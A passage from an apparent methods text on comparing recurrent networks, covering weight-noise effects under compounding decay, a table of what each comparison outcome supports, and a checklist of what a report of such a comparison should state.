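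The result on weight noise does not apply directly to recurrent networks, because they reuse their weights at every step and errors compound. For example, a unit with a decay factor of 0.99 keeps 37 per cent of a value after 100 steps, but it would keep 13 per cent with a factor of 0.98 and 100 per cent with a factor of 1. The simple sum above therefore no longer gives the effect of weight noise, but one can measure it by making small random changes to both networks' weights and recomputing the 48-entry table.

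### What each outcome permits

| Outcome for two networks with the same graph | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Untrained networks have the same graph too | The match is not evidence about how they do the task |
| The transition tables differ | The networks compute different functions on those pulses |
| The tables agree only at the trained pulse size and delay | Same response to single trained pulses from rest |
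| The tables agree for all the pulses, delays and disturbances tested | Same wider behaviour within the tested range |
| Transfer fails | No map of the type tried links the states, but the mechanism may still be the same |
| Transfer works, but also with an untrained network | The map may have created the match |
| Transfer works both ways, fails with the controls, and removing the transferred part harms both networks | The networks probably share that variable and use it |

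A report of such a comparison should state:

- the constant inputs at which the graphs agree, and the tolerance and starting states of the search
- how many networks were trained, how many were left out, and why
- the results for the control networks, next to those for the networks of interest
- the pulse sizes, delays and disturbances tested, with separate scores for entries that should and should not change
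- the type of map, the number of coordinates moved, and the score in each direction on new data
- the effect of removing the transferred part, and how far swapped states lie from natural ones
- whether the conclusion concerns training behaviour, wider behaviour or mechanism, and for which inputs
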